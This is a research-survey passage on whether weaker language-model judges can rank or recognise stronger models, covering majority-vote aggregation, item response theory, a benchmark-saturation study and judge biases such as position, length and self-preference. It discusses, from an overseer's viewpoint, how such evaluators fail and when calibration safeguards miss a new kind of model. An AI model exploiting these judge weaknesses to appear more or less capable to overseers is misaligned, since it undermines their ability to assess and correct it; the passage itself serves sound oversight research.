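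These results concern correctness, and a judge that misses a strong source's errors may still recognise that the source is strong. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B reads one wrong solution from each of the two sources and names as more capable the source whose solution it accepts, guessing if it accepts both or neither. If its verdicts are independent, it accepts only the stronger source's solution 56% of the time (0.83 × 0.68) and only the weaker source's 5% of the time (0.17 × 0.32). Splitting the remaining 38% evenly gives an accuracy of about 75%. The judge would order the sources fairly well because it accepts the stronger one's errors more often, but an overseer could not rely on its approval of either solution.

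### Adding up weak verdicts

A judge that does only slightly better than chance on one question may do much better when we take the majority of its verdicts over many. Suppose it compares the same two sources on 400 questions, and each verdict has an independent 55% chance of being right. It will get 220 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 10. The majority is wrong only if fewer than 200 verdicts are right, which is two standard deviations below the mean, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. With 100 questions it would be right about 84% of the time, and with 25 about 69%.

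This is an application of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. The size of the majority also carries information. If each verdict is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, and one side leads by d verdicts, the majority is right with probability

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d),

as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) explains. With p = 0.55, a split of 205 to 195 gives 88%, and a split of 220 to 180 gives more than 99.9%. Only the margin counts, so ten unanimous verdicts are as strong as 205 against 195.

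The gain disappears if the errors systematically favour the weaker source. Suppose the judge takes length as a sign of capability and the weaker source writes longer answers, so that each verdict is right only 45% of the time. The majority of 400 verdicts is then right about 2% of the time, and asking more questions lowers that figure further. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* similarly warns that more data can make an evaluation more confidently wrong if it combines the verdicts under a mistaken model.

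A judge's accuracy can also vary from one pair of sources to another, even if it averages 55%. If these accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points, about one pair in six falls below 50%. The majority of 400 verdicts is then right on about 81% of pairs, compared with 98% if accuracy were 55% on every pair. Asking more questions cannot raise the 81% above 84%.

Real judges show errors of this kind. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites studies in which the errors depended on answer position and prompt wording. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of its stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. Repeated votes from one judge also improved accuracy less than independent votes would have. The 400 verdicts therefore need to come from different questions, and even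 then a fixed bias toward long answers would affect all of them. Errors that different judges share, the subject of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), limit panels in a similar way.

Most other biases are harder to isolate than position bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that experimenters cannot measure these biases from a judge's verdicts alone, so a statistical correction depends on their prior assumptions. If a judge prefers a source whose answers are longer, it may be favoring length, or the answers may actually be better. Systems of known capability, such as those the saturation study used for calibration, provide the missing information.

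### Rankings from scores with unknown errors

Calibration is impossible if no system's true performance is known. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, ask whether a judge's scores can still rank systems correctly. They assume an unlimited supply of questions, which removes sampling error and leaves only the judge's unknown errors.

With right-or-wrong scoring, the answer is yes under two assumptions. The judge must be more likely to mark an answer right when it is right than when it is wrong, and both probabilities must be the same for every system. Call these probabilities a and b, with a greater than b. A system whose answers are right with frequency π then receives the mark "right" with frequency

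b + π(a − b).

Because a − b is positive, a system with a higher π gets more "right" marks on average, even if nobody knows a or b. For example, if a is 0.60 and b is 0.50, a system that is right 80% of the time gets 58% "right" marks, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 56%. The order is correct, but the 20-point difference in accuracy shrinks to 2 points. It would take about 4,900 independent questions for that 2-point difference to reach two standard errors.

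A judge may treat its own answers differently from other systems' answers. Vossler and colleagues show that two judges and at least four systems are still enough to recover the ranking if each judge is consistent towards every system except itself.

When a judge uses three or more score levels, the same kind of evidence may support opposite rankings. Suppose a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems, giving 0 points for a wrong answer, 1 for a partly right answer and 2 for a right answer.

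| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X, as marked | 50 | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| System Y, as marked | 45 | 35 | 20 | 75 |
| System X, if the judge marks half of all partly right answers as wrong | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| System Y, if the judge marks half of all partly right answers as wrong | 10 | 70 | 20 | 110 |

X is better if the marks are accurate, but Y is better if the judge is harsh on partly right answers. An accurate judge and a harsh one would give the same marks here, and the harsh judge treats both systems alike, so the marks can't show which ranking is true.

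The difference comes from the number of dimensions. With two levels, the share of answers marked right fully describes a system's marks, so every system lies on a line. The judge's unknown errors shift and compress the line but keep the systems in order. With three levels, describing a system's marks takes two numbers, so each system has a position in a triangle. Ranking the systems requires knowing how much a middle mark is worth compared with a top mark, which depends on the judge's errors. An accurate judge's "partly right" mark stands for one point, but the harsh judge's stands for two because that judge marks half of the partly right answers as wrong.

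Some rankings hold despite this uncertainty. If two systems receive very different marks, their order may be the same under every plausible set of judge errors. Marks for many varied systems also narrow down the judge's possible errors, and prior knowledge of the judge can help.

Vossler and colleagues also tested two relatively weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on a range of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Rankings based on a plain average of the judges' right-or-wrong marks correlated with the answer key's rankings at 0.72 on GPQA and 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of questions. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. These results measure how well the judges rank systems by correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about recognising capability.

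Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of one source's wrong solutions and 83% of another's, which casts doubt on the assumption that a judge makes the same errors with every system. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct solutions from either source, and that the source with more obvious errors is right 50% of the time while the one with more convincing errors is right 40% of the time. The judge would then accept 64% of the first source's solutions and 88% of the second's, ranking the less accurate source higher.

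On saturated items, which both sources answer correctly, accurate right-or-wrong marks cannot rank the sources. The judge has to use another criterion, such as rigour. If it grades rigour on three or more levels, its unknown harshness can again reverse the order. A yes-or-no question, such as whether an answer justifies every step, avoids that reversal if the judge's errors are the same for every source. This ranks the sources by how often they justify every step, and an experimenter would still have to show that the ranking matches measured capability.

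## Experiments that ask which answer came from the more capable system

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, the source of the Hamiltonian example, seems to be the only published experiment that asks judges which of two sources is more capable and checks their replies against measured capability. The researchers used the verdicts to predict how well models would do on harder questions that the judges never saw. These predictions were far better than a simple baseline for models released in late 2025 and early 2026. They were no better than the baseline for several earlier periods, and the judges badly underrated the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

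The practical motive for these experiments is that benchmarks saturate, meaning they stop distinguishing between the strongest models. The survey *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that saturation becomes more common as benchmarks age, and that keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers can still use a saturated benchmark to study other aspects of performance, such as reliability and efficiency. The saturation study tests whether such a benchmark still provides information about capability itself.

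### Predicting hard questions from easy ones

The researchers grouped models into half-year periods by release date. For each period, they used the previous period's models as references of known capability and tried to predict the capability of the new models, called targets. The main results cover 16 targets, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, with seven or eight references for each period. All 16 are open-weight, because the makers of closed reasoning models usually hide the reasoning. The tests cover science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. In the coding and cybersecurity tests, a model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line.

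To measure capability, the researchers use a fuller version of item response theory than the simple equation for easy questions. A system of capability θ answers a question correctly with probability

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. c is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 1/4 for a question with four options and 0 for an open question. Suppose two systems with capabilities 0 and 1.7 answer a four-option question of difficulty 1. If the discrimination is 2, the weaker system answers correctly 34% of the time and the stronger one 85%. If it is 0.5, the figures are 53% and 69%, so the result is much weaker evidence of either system's capability.

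A program fits a and b for every question, and θ for every model, to the full record of right and wrong answers. The researchers then keep the question values fixed and recompute each model's θ from the harder questions alone. They test how well the judges' verdicts predict this second θ. The judges read answers to up to 100 of the easier questions per domain, drawn evenly from four levels of difficulty.

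A judge compares two models on a question only if both answered it correctly, and the prompt tells the judge that they did. Without this rule, a judge could do well just by spotting wrong answers, which would show only that it can grade. When both answers are correct, the judge has to rely on how the models reached them. Mistakes can still help the judge, because a model may reach a correct final answer through faulty working or, on a multiple-choice question, by a lucky guess.

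The judge reads the full transcript, including the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' output, as well as the answer a user would see. It compares every target with every reference, and the references with one another, but never two targets. The researchers use the comparisons between references to calibrate the judge. If its verdicts then imply that a target is 2 units above a reference at 0.3, that comparison puts the target at 2.3. The final prediction is a weighted average of these estimates over all references and benchmarks, pulled slightly towards the references' mean. The average gives more weight to benchmarks on which the judge's verdicts track capability closely.

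### How accurate the predictions were

The baseline assigns every target the average capability of the references. The researchers tried three other methods. One is a formula based on countable features of the text, such as its length and the frequency of hedging words. Another uses embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text that a separate model produces. In the third, a judge reads one transcript at a time and scores the model's capability from 1 to 10. The table gives the average squared difference between predicted and measured capability.

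| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Science | Mathematics | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Single-transcript scores | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.01 |
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 1.37 |

A squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.5 units, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline. An error of 0.5 units is about a third of the 1.45-unit gap in science between gpt-oss-20b and kimi-k2-thinking, a weak and a strong model of late 2025.

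The researchers' main statistical test also accounts for how stable each method is. They leave out one reference at a time, measure how far the method's prediction misses it, and use those misses to put a margin of uncertainty around each prediction. They then compare the probability density that each method assigns to the target's true capability. On average, pairwise judging assigns about twice the baseline's density, a significant difference (p = .005). No other method beats the baseline on this test over all domains, although embeddings and single-transcript scores do reduce the squared error significantly. Within single domains, the gain from pairwise judging is significant only in coding and cybersecurity. Its average error is also lower in science and mathematics, but those differences could be due to chance.

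Pairwise judging had a smaller advantage when the researchers fitted a statistical model to the individual errors, allowing for differences between domains. In that analysis, the error of pairwise judging was 0.42 times the baseline's, with a plausible range from 0.20 to 0.93, compared with 0.19 times when dividing the two averages in the table.

The single-transcript scores do worse partly because judges may give very different solutions the same score. Kimi-k2-thinking gave both Hamiltonian solutions a 6, which the prompt defines as the level of the top 1% of people, although it consistently preferred the longer one when it saw them together. However, judging one half-year's models by direct comparison cost $55 to $105, compared with $2 to $7 for single scores.

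The poor result for the formula based on text features suggests that the judges used more than length and vocabulary. But the researchers had to fit the formula's 13 features to only seven or eight reference models, so a judge that relied partly on length could still outperform it.

### How strong the judges were

The judge always comes from the reference period, so it is usually older than the targets. From the three strongest references, the researchers choose the one whose verdicts best predict the other references' capabilities. The table compares the chosen judges with the targets. The capability scores here come from all questions in a domain.

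| Period and domain | Judge | Judge's capability | Targets above the judge | Judge's error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, science | MiniMax-M1 | 0.98 | 5 of 8 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Late 2025, mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.76 | 6 of 8 | 0.27 | 2.23 |
| Late 2025, coding | MiniMax-M1 | 0.87 | 3 of 8 | 0.17 | 2.65 |
| Late 2025, cybersecurity | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.90 | 2 of 8 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
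| Early 2026, science | MiniMax-M2 | 1.24 | 7 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Early 2026, mathematics | kimi-k2-thinking | 1.64 | 1 of 8 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Early 2026, coding | kimi-k2-thinking | 1.07 | 6 of 8 | 0.11 | 1.64 |
| Early 2026, cybersecurity | kimi-k2-thinking | 1.01 | 8 of 8 | 0.20 | 1.70 |

Many of these differences are within the margins of error, which are about 0.15 in science and mathematics and up to 0.4 in cybersecurity. Even so, the last row comes closest to testing a weaker judge on stronger sources. Every target scored above kimi-k2-thinking in cybersecurity, by between 0.10 and 1.11, and the judge's verdicts still placed them well. Early-2026 mathematics was the only task in which the judge scored above nearly all the targets, and the only one in the table where it did worse than the baseline. Being stronger than the sources was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for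 good predictions.

The judge, kimi-k2-thinking, rarely compared two sources that were both stronger than itself. In the cybersecurity task, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only reference that scored higher than the judge. Of the 64 target–reference pairs, 48 matched a target with a reference weaker than the judge, and another 8 matched it with the judge's own transcripts. The researchers rate a very strong target mainly by how often the judge prefers it to much weaker models.

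A judge can also achieve a low error by recognising that a new generation is better overall, without telling its members apart. In early 2026, the eight cybersecurity targets differed little from one another, with a score variance of about 0.09. A forecaster who knew their average score and predicted it for all eight would therefore have had a squared error of about 0.09, while the judge's error was 0.20. The comparison is rough, because the judge's error covers capability on the harder questions only, but it provides no evidence that kimi-k2-thinking separated the stronger targets from the weaker ones.

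Late-2025 coding is the only one of the eight tasks in which the judge's error (0.17) was clearly below the variance (0.62), so MiniMax-M1's verdicts must have separated the targets. However, five of the eight targets scored below MiniMax-M1, and the other three were at most 0.25 above it. The clearest evidence that a judge can separate sources of the same generation therefore comes from sources at or below its own level.

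The researchers do not report how often judges pick the more capable model in a single comparison. This rate cannot be inferred from the prediction errors, because predictions can be good even when individual verdicts are often wrong. If a judge picks the stronger of two models that are 1 unit apart only 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41, so calibration sets k to 0.41. With 100 independent verdicts, chance alone would put the estimated gap off by about 0.5 units. Averaging over eight references would reduce this to about 0.18, well below the typical error in the experiment.

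The choice of judge also matters somewhat. When the researchers repeated each task with the other two candidate judges, the error changed by a median of 0.30. They consider this small because the median gap between pairwise judging and the baseline was 1.09. But 0.30 is larger than the average error of 0.26, so the accuracy of any one prediction could depend a good deal on the judge.

The references include the judge's own transcripts, unlabeled, so in some comparisons a judge reads its own work beside a stronger model's. The researchers found that removing these comparisons did not affect the results. They do not report how often judges preferred their own transcripts. They also never asked a judge whether it was weaker than a source, so the study does not test whether judges can tell.

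### What the judges rely on

To find out which parts of the transcripts were informative, the researchers removed some parts and repeated the predictions. They first cut each transcript into thirds. Removing any one third made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. In cybersecurity, removing the last third raised the squared error by 0.43 and removing the middle third raised it by 0.16. In science, removing the middle third raised it by 0.19, though this result was less robust. These increases are small compared with the advantage over the baseline, so a judge with limited room in its prompt could work from part of a transcript. In cybersecurity, that part would need to include the end, because the last third was the only one that beat the baseline by itself.

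Removing a model's reasoning raised the error more, from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. The rise in mathematics, from 0.31 to 0.51, was not significant. Removing tool calls and their output raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity but had no effect in coding, although they make up about half the transcript in both domains. Removing the messages that a model writes outside its reasoning had no significant effect in any domain.

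Most language models used as judges see only finished answers. In the science domain, the judge's error without the reasoning was 0.94, worse than the baseline's 0.65. Much of the information it had used to compare the models was apparently in that reasoning. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts still show what the model did after the reasoning is removed, and in those domains the judge's error stayed well below the baseline's.

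The same contrast appears when the researchers use judgments from one domain to predict capability in another. Judgments of coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted scores in mathematics and science about as well as judgments of transcripts from those subjects did, with errors between 0.08 and 0.31. Judgments of mathematics and science transcripts predicted coding capability poorly, with errors of 2.52 and 1.59, compared with 0.14 for coding transcripts. The reason may be that a long task with tools gives a model more opportunities to show how it plans and recovers from mistakes. But coding and cybersecurity also differ from mathematics and science in subject, so the researchers can't yet say whether the format or the subject explains the contrast.

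### Closed models and larger gaps

Overseers need such estimates more for closed models than for open-weight models with visible reasoning, so the researchers tested six closed models in coding: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. To make the comparison fair, they hid the reasoning of both open and closed models. Pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models and for all eight open-weight targets from early 2026. No other method did significantly better than the baseline for either group. The test covers only coding, one of the domains where judging works best, and the baseline is easy to beat when the targets are much stronger than the references.

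The researchers also checked whether predictions get worse when a target is far more capable than the strongest reference. The squared error of pairwise judging showed no significant trend in any domain, while the error of every other method rose as the gap grew. This is encouraging for oversight, because judges have the most trouble grading the strongest new models. But each domain had only 16 targets, so the test could miss a moderate trend, and all the targets came from the six months immediately after the references.

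Accuracy falls over longer intervals. The researchers predicted the science scores of the early-2026 models from older and older references, using judges from the same period as the references. The error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. The error of 0.47 was slightly worse than the baseline's 0.45 with the newer references, so a recent average was about as useful as an older judge.

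This could happen because the sources have become too strong for the judge, or because they work in an unfamiliar way. To separate the two explanations, the researchers kept the references fixed and predicted both older and newer models. The average error was 0.59 for models two periods away and 0.14 for models one period away, and whether they were older or newer made no significant difference. Older models are mostly weaker, so a source's strength alone can't explain the loss of accuracy. Judges seem to have trouble with models unlike the ones used for calibration.

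### Where the judges failed

The results from late 2025 and early 2026 look less reliable when compared with those from earlier periods. In science and mathematics, the researchers could repeat the experiment for periods back to early 2024, which gives ten tests. Pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of them.

| Test | Judge | Judge's error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, early 2024 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.61 | 1.61 |
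| Science, late 2024 | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mathematics, early 2025 | Llama-3.3-70B | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Mathematics, early 2026 | kimi-k2-thinking | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In the first two tests, the judge's error equals the baseline's to two decimal places. The method falls back on the references' average when a judge's verdicts do not track capability, so the match suggests that these verdicts had almost no effect on the predictions. Calibration was a safeguard here because it let the researchers see that the judge could not order the references before they made any prediction about new models.

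The safeguard failed in early-2025 mathematics. Llama-3.3-70B had been calibrated on models from late 2024, none of which was a reasoning model, but five of the eight targets were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528. The error was 6.20 for these five, compared with 0.24 for the other three, which is about as low as in the main results. The predictions for the reasoning models were between 2.1 and 3.0 units below the models' measured capability.

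These figures make it very likely that the judge preferred older and weaker models in most comparisons with the five reasoning models. Giving all eight targets the references' average produces a total squared error of 27.3 (8 × 3.41). The judge's total on the five reasoning models alone was 31.0 (5 × 6.20). Since the judge rated all five too low, its predictions for them must have averaged below the older references' average.

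The reasoning models scored between about 1.3 and 2.0 units above Llama-3.3-70B in mathematics, a wider gap than any in the early-2026 cybersecurity task. But the gap can't fully explain the judge's error, because the judge could have ranked these models first without following everything they did. The researchers suspected that the reasoning text misled it. When they removed the text, the error fell to 3.37, still far above 0.24, and with only five models the improvement was not statistically significant. They conclude that the relation between models' writing and their capability had changed. A judge used to short, tidy solutions might treat pages of trial and self-correction as a sign of weakness, though the experiment doesn't test this.

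Like pairwise judging, the text-feature formula failed in that period. Its error in mathematics was 578, presumably because it had been fitted to short solutions and gave absurd values for very long ones. In science, however, pairwise judging handled the same reasoning models fairly well, with an error of 0.65 when Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, compared with 1.16 for the baseline.

The mathematics result is worrying for an overseer because the calibration data showed no sign of the problem. The judge ordered the reference models well enough to pass, but then rated a new kind of model near the bottom even though it was more capable than any of them. Researchers could easily correct earlier failures of this kind once they had measured the new models by other means, but on a saturated benchmark they might have no other way to measure them.

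As the researchers added questions, accuracy often stopped improving, and in early-2026 mathematics it got worse. A bias shared by all the verdicts would produce this pattern, so collecting more verdicts would not necessarily help. Averaging the predictions of all three candidate judges reduced the error from 1.61 to 0.58 in early-2024 mathematics and from 3.97 to 2.75 in early-2025 mathematics, but made little difference in most other tasks.

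The definition of an easy question also affects the results. In the main experiment, the three strongest references had to solve a question for it to count as easy, but weaker models could still fail it. When the researchers required every reference and target to solve each question, the judge's error over all domains rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. It rose from 0.07 to 0.19 times in coding and from 0.19 to 0.40 times in cybersecurity, still clearly better than the baseline. It reached 0.81 times in mathematics and 1.18 times in science, where the judge did slightly worse than the baseline.

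The stricter rule removes questions that some weak models fail, which may be the ones where a strong correct solution is easiest to tell from a weak one. It also moves those questions into the set that measures capability, which changes the values to predict. The science score of gpt-oss-20b, for example, fell from 0.01 to −0.95 when eight references had to solve each question. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate. But a benchmark that every current model has mastered is closer to the strict version than to the original, and the researchers have not shown that judges can give useful results on such a benchmark for short science problems.

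### Studies that ask a similar question

The researchers know of no earlier work that used correct answers from saturated benchmarks in this way. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* reports the closest other test, a small experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet guessed the size class of four models from code they had written. It was right for 75% of the samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is from its own family, 25% of those from Mistral Instruct, and 15% of those from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Random guessing among the four classes would be right 25% of the time. Size is a rough stand-in for capability, and a judge could answer by recognising a related model and recalling its size. The experiment gives no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could estimate the size of an unfamiliar model from its code.

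In the main experiment of that paper, judges chose the family behind an answer from a list of five. They were right 33.8% of the time for models released before the judges' training data ended, and 14.9% of the time for newer ones, below the 20% expected from guessing. The judges in the saturation study were also reading answers from models newer than themselves, so they probably did not rank many of the targets by recognising them. Newer judges might rank many targets this way. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 was considerably better than Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, at identifying which person wrote a text.

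*It's How You Ask* (2026), a study of gender bias, includes a prompt much like a capability question, in which GPT-4 reads two professional documents and judges which author seems more competent and more intelligent. The same model wrote both documents in each pair, one from a prompt in language associated with women and the other from a prompt in language associated with men. There is no capability gap to detect, so a consistent preference could only reflect how the wording of the prompt changed the document. The saturation study has no such control. Its judges are always told that one model is more capable, and they never see two transcripts from the same model.

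People can also mistake a system's manner for its ability. In a pilot for *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), 15 people each chatted with one of two language models. The results suggested that a smaller model could seem at least as intelligent as a larger one if it replied faster or was more engaging. This is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and the models came from different families. But the participants, like a model comparing anonymous answers, had to judge a system from a short sample of its text.

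A model that recognises a stronger source may still not make good use of it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), groups of language models discussed tasks on which one member was better than the rest. The groups did substantially worse than their best member, even when the prompt named that member and urged the others to defer. Naming the expert improved results only modestly compared with leaving the group to identify it. The researchers conclude that identifying the expert is not the main obstacle. However, the result does not show that the groups identified the expert correctly, because a group that ignored expertise would also gain little from being told which member was the expert.

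## Experiments in which weaker judges rank stronger systems by preference

In most experiments with judges, the judge only picks the better of two answers. The experimenter then ranks the systems by how often their answers win and checks whether that ranking matches measured capability. A match is indirect evidence about whether the judge can tell which of two systems is stronger, since it may have picked each answer because it looked correct or tidy. But in some of these experiments, the judge is much weaker than the systems whose answers it compares.

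### Ranking systems without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether a judge's preferences can reproduce a ranking by accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known answers: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so every system had to write its own answer. A judge without the answer key then saw two answers to the same question and chose the one it was more confident was correct. For each benchmark, they used 5,000 to 115,000 of these verdicts to fit a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 10 to 27 systems.

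With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the ranking was close to the accuracy ranking on four benchmarks. Only 6% to 9% of the pairs of systems were in the wrong order, and Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, was above 0.9. Remeli and Hardt's abstract reports a correlation above 0.9 for all five benchmarks, but their detailed results support this for only four. On those four, gpt-oss-20b was in the top half of the systems, so it was mostly ranking systems that were no stronger than itself.

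SimpleQA is the clearest test of a weak judge, because gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, while the three best systems it ranked answered 45% to 54% correctly. Its comparisons of the 11 systems put 11 of the 55 pairs (20%) in the wrong order. When it instead marked each answer right or wrong separately, the resulting ranking had 21 pairs (38.2%) in the wrong order. A random ranking would get half of them wrong on average.

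The researchers repeated the test with four other judges. The table gives Kendall's tau between each judge's ranking on SimpleQA and the accuracy ranking.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Tau from comparing | Tau from marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.16 | −0.48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 9.6% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.96 |

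Comparing answers worked better than marking them for three of the four weak judges. But the tau for a random ranking of 11 systems typically differs from zero by about 0.23, so phi-4's 0.16 and Gemma's 0.24 could easily be luck. Only the two gpt-oss models provide evidence that a judge can rank systems that answer far more questions correctly than it does.

The reference ranking is also narrower than the one in the saturation study. It is based on each system's accuracy on the same questions the judge sees, whereas the saturation study measures capability on other, harder questions. A judge could reproduce this narrower ranking by preferring correct answers, without detecting anything more general about the systems.

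### Why comparing can work when marking fails

A judge that doesn't know the answer to a question has to mark responses right or wrong by how plausible they look, which depends partly on the question. Suppose a judge rates plausibility from 0 to 100 and marks everything above 50 as right. On an obscure topic, where every answer looks doubtful, it might rate the stronger system's answer 40 and the weaker one's 30, and mark both wrong. On a familiar topic, it might rate them 80 and 70, and mark both right. Both systems get the same marks, but a direct comparison favours the stronger one each time because the topic shifts both ratings equally.

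SimpleQA has a separate problem, which is that some systems often decline to answer. The accuracy ranking leaves those questions out of a system's score. The marking prompt had a category for non-answers, but phi-4 marked 76.7% of them as incorrect, so systems that often decline, such as the Claude models, fell in its ranking. Remeli and Hardt removed pairs containing a non-answer from the comparisons. Phi-4 therefore had an easier task when comparing than when marking, and this difference may also explain some of gpt-oss-20b's improvement.

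Marking answers as right or wrong can produce a fairly good ranking even when the marker is poor, as it did with Gemma. Gemma marked 91.3% of attempted answers as right, although even the best system's accuracy was only 53.8%, so a "right" mark was almost no evidence that a given answer was correct. But it marked 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from the three weakest systems as wrong, compared with 1.2% to 2.2% for the three strongest.

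Averaged over all five benchmarks, comparing and marking worked about equally well for the three OpenAI judges, with taus between 0.76 and 0.85. For phi-4, the average tau was 0.60 for comparing and 0.03 for marking. This is some reason to prefer comparing when the judge's ability is unknown, though Gemma's results on SimpleQA favor marking.

### Style, self-preference and pairs of equal correctness

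In almost 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to decide by something other than correctness. Remeli and Hardt checked two likely influences by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, one set for length, headings, bold text and lists, and another for answers from the judge's own model family. The corrected rankings matched accuracy only slightly better than the originals, so although the judges may well have had these biases, they did little to distort the rankings.

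When the researchers kept only pairs whose two answers were equally correct, the average tau for gpt-oss-20b fell from 0.80 to 0.68. The more accurate system still tended to win, which might suggest that judges notice subtle signs of capability. This setup is close to that of the saturation study, where judges compare two correct answers.

Remeli and Hardt found a cruder cause, which they call echo. Some systems continue past their final answer, repeating it or inventing further questions and answering those. On BIG-Bench Hard, 65% of answers had echo, with rates ranging from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. To test its effect, they took pairs without echo and appended three copies of the question and answer to one answer in each pair. The judge, o3, chose the first answer 65% of the time when neither had echo, 29% when the first had it, and 81% when the second did.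 When exactly one answer was correct, echo made no clear difference.

Echo is a good sign that a model is weak when the group includes very small models. It would not help a judge rank systems that always stop where they should, as most leading systems presumably do. Because o3 is a strong judge, the experiment does not show whether a weaker judge would also ignore echo when one answer is correct.

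The systems were also easier to rank because the researchers dropped those whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. The effect was small on GSM8K, where restoring them, for a total of 41 systems instead of 27, lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82.

### How reliability varies with the judge

Stronger judges usually judge better. In Mahbub and Feng's experiment, the larger models were less sensitive to the order of the answers and more accurate, both at answering questions and at picking the correct answer from a pair. DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate when the judge's own answer was the wrong one, because it tended to stick to its own reasoning.

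After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found that judges gave higher scores to other models that behave like them. Accuracy influenced the scores more when the judge was more capable, but the bias remained in the best judges. A weak judge might therefore underrate a strong system partly because the two behave differently.

The link between a judge's strength and its consistency is close enough that one group proposes to measure the first by the second. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, had 24 models judge 2,800 pairs of answers from 35 systems. The pairs formed 140 matchups between two systems, with both orders equally common. If a judge prefers one system in a share p of a matchup's comparisons, counting ties as half, its consistency is

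1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p) over the matchups).

A judge scores 0 if it splits its choices evenly in every matchup, 0.64 if it prefers the same system 90% of the time, and 1 if it always prefers the same system.

These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Elo scores, which are based on human votes in Chatbot Arena. Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this to matchups between systems far apart in strength, which strong judges separate more reliably than weak judges do. No judge reliably separates two systems of similar strength. The ten matchups with the widest gaps gave a correlation of 0.88 on their own.

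Among the strongest judges, however, the correlation was only 0.12, so consistency can identify a weak judge but not the best one. A judge can also be consistent without being correct. For example, one that always chose the longer answer would score highly if some systems regularly wrote more than others. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also does without known answers, but uses the comparisons of a whole jury of judges. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the ranking of the texts and the reliability of each judge together. The reliability estimates correlate strongly with a separate measure of how well the judges' preferences avoid circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

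Among recent judges, greater consistency does not always mean closer agreement with people. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems in Chatbot Arena, with each pair shown in both orders. The table compares the judges with the human voters. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tau measures how closely the rankings of the nine systems match.

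| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Kappa on single pairs | Tau for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 0.05 | 0.17 |

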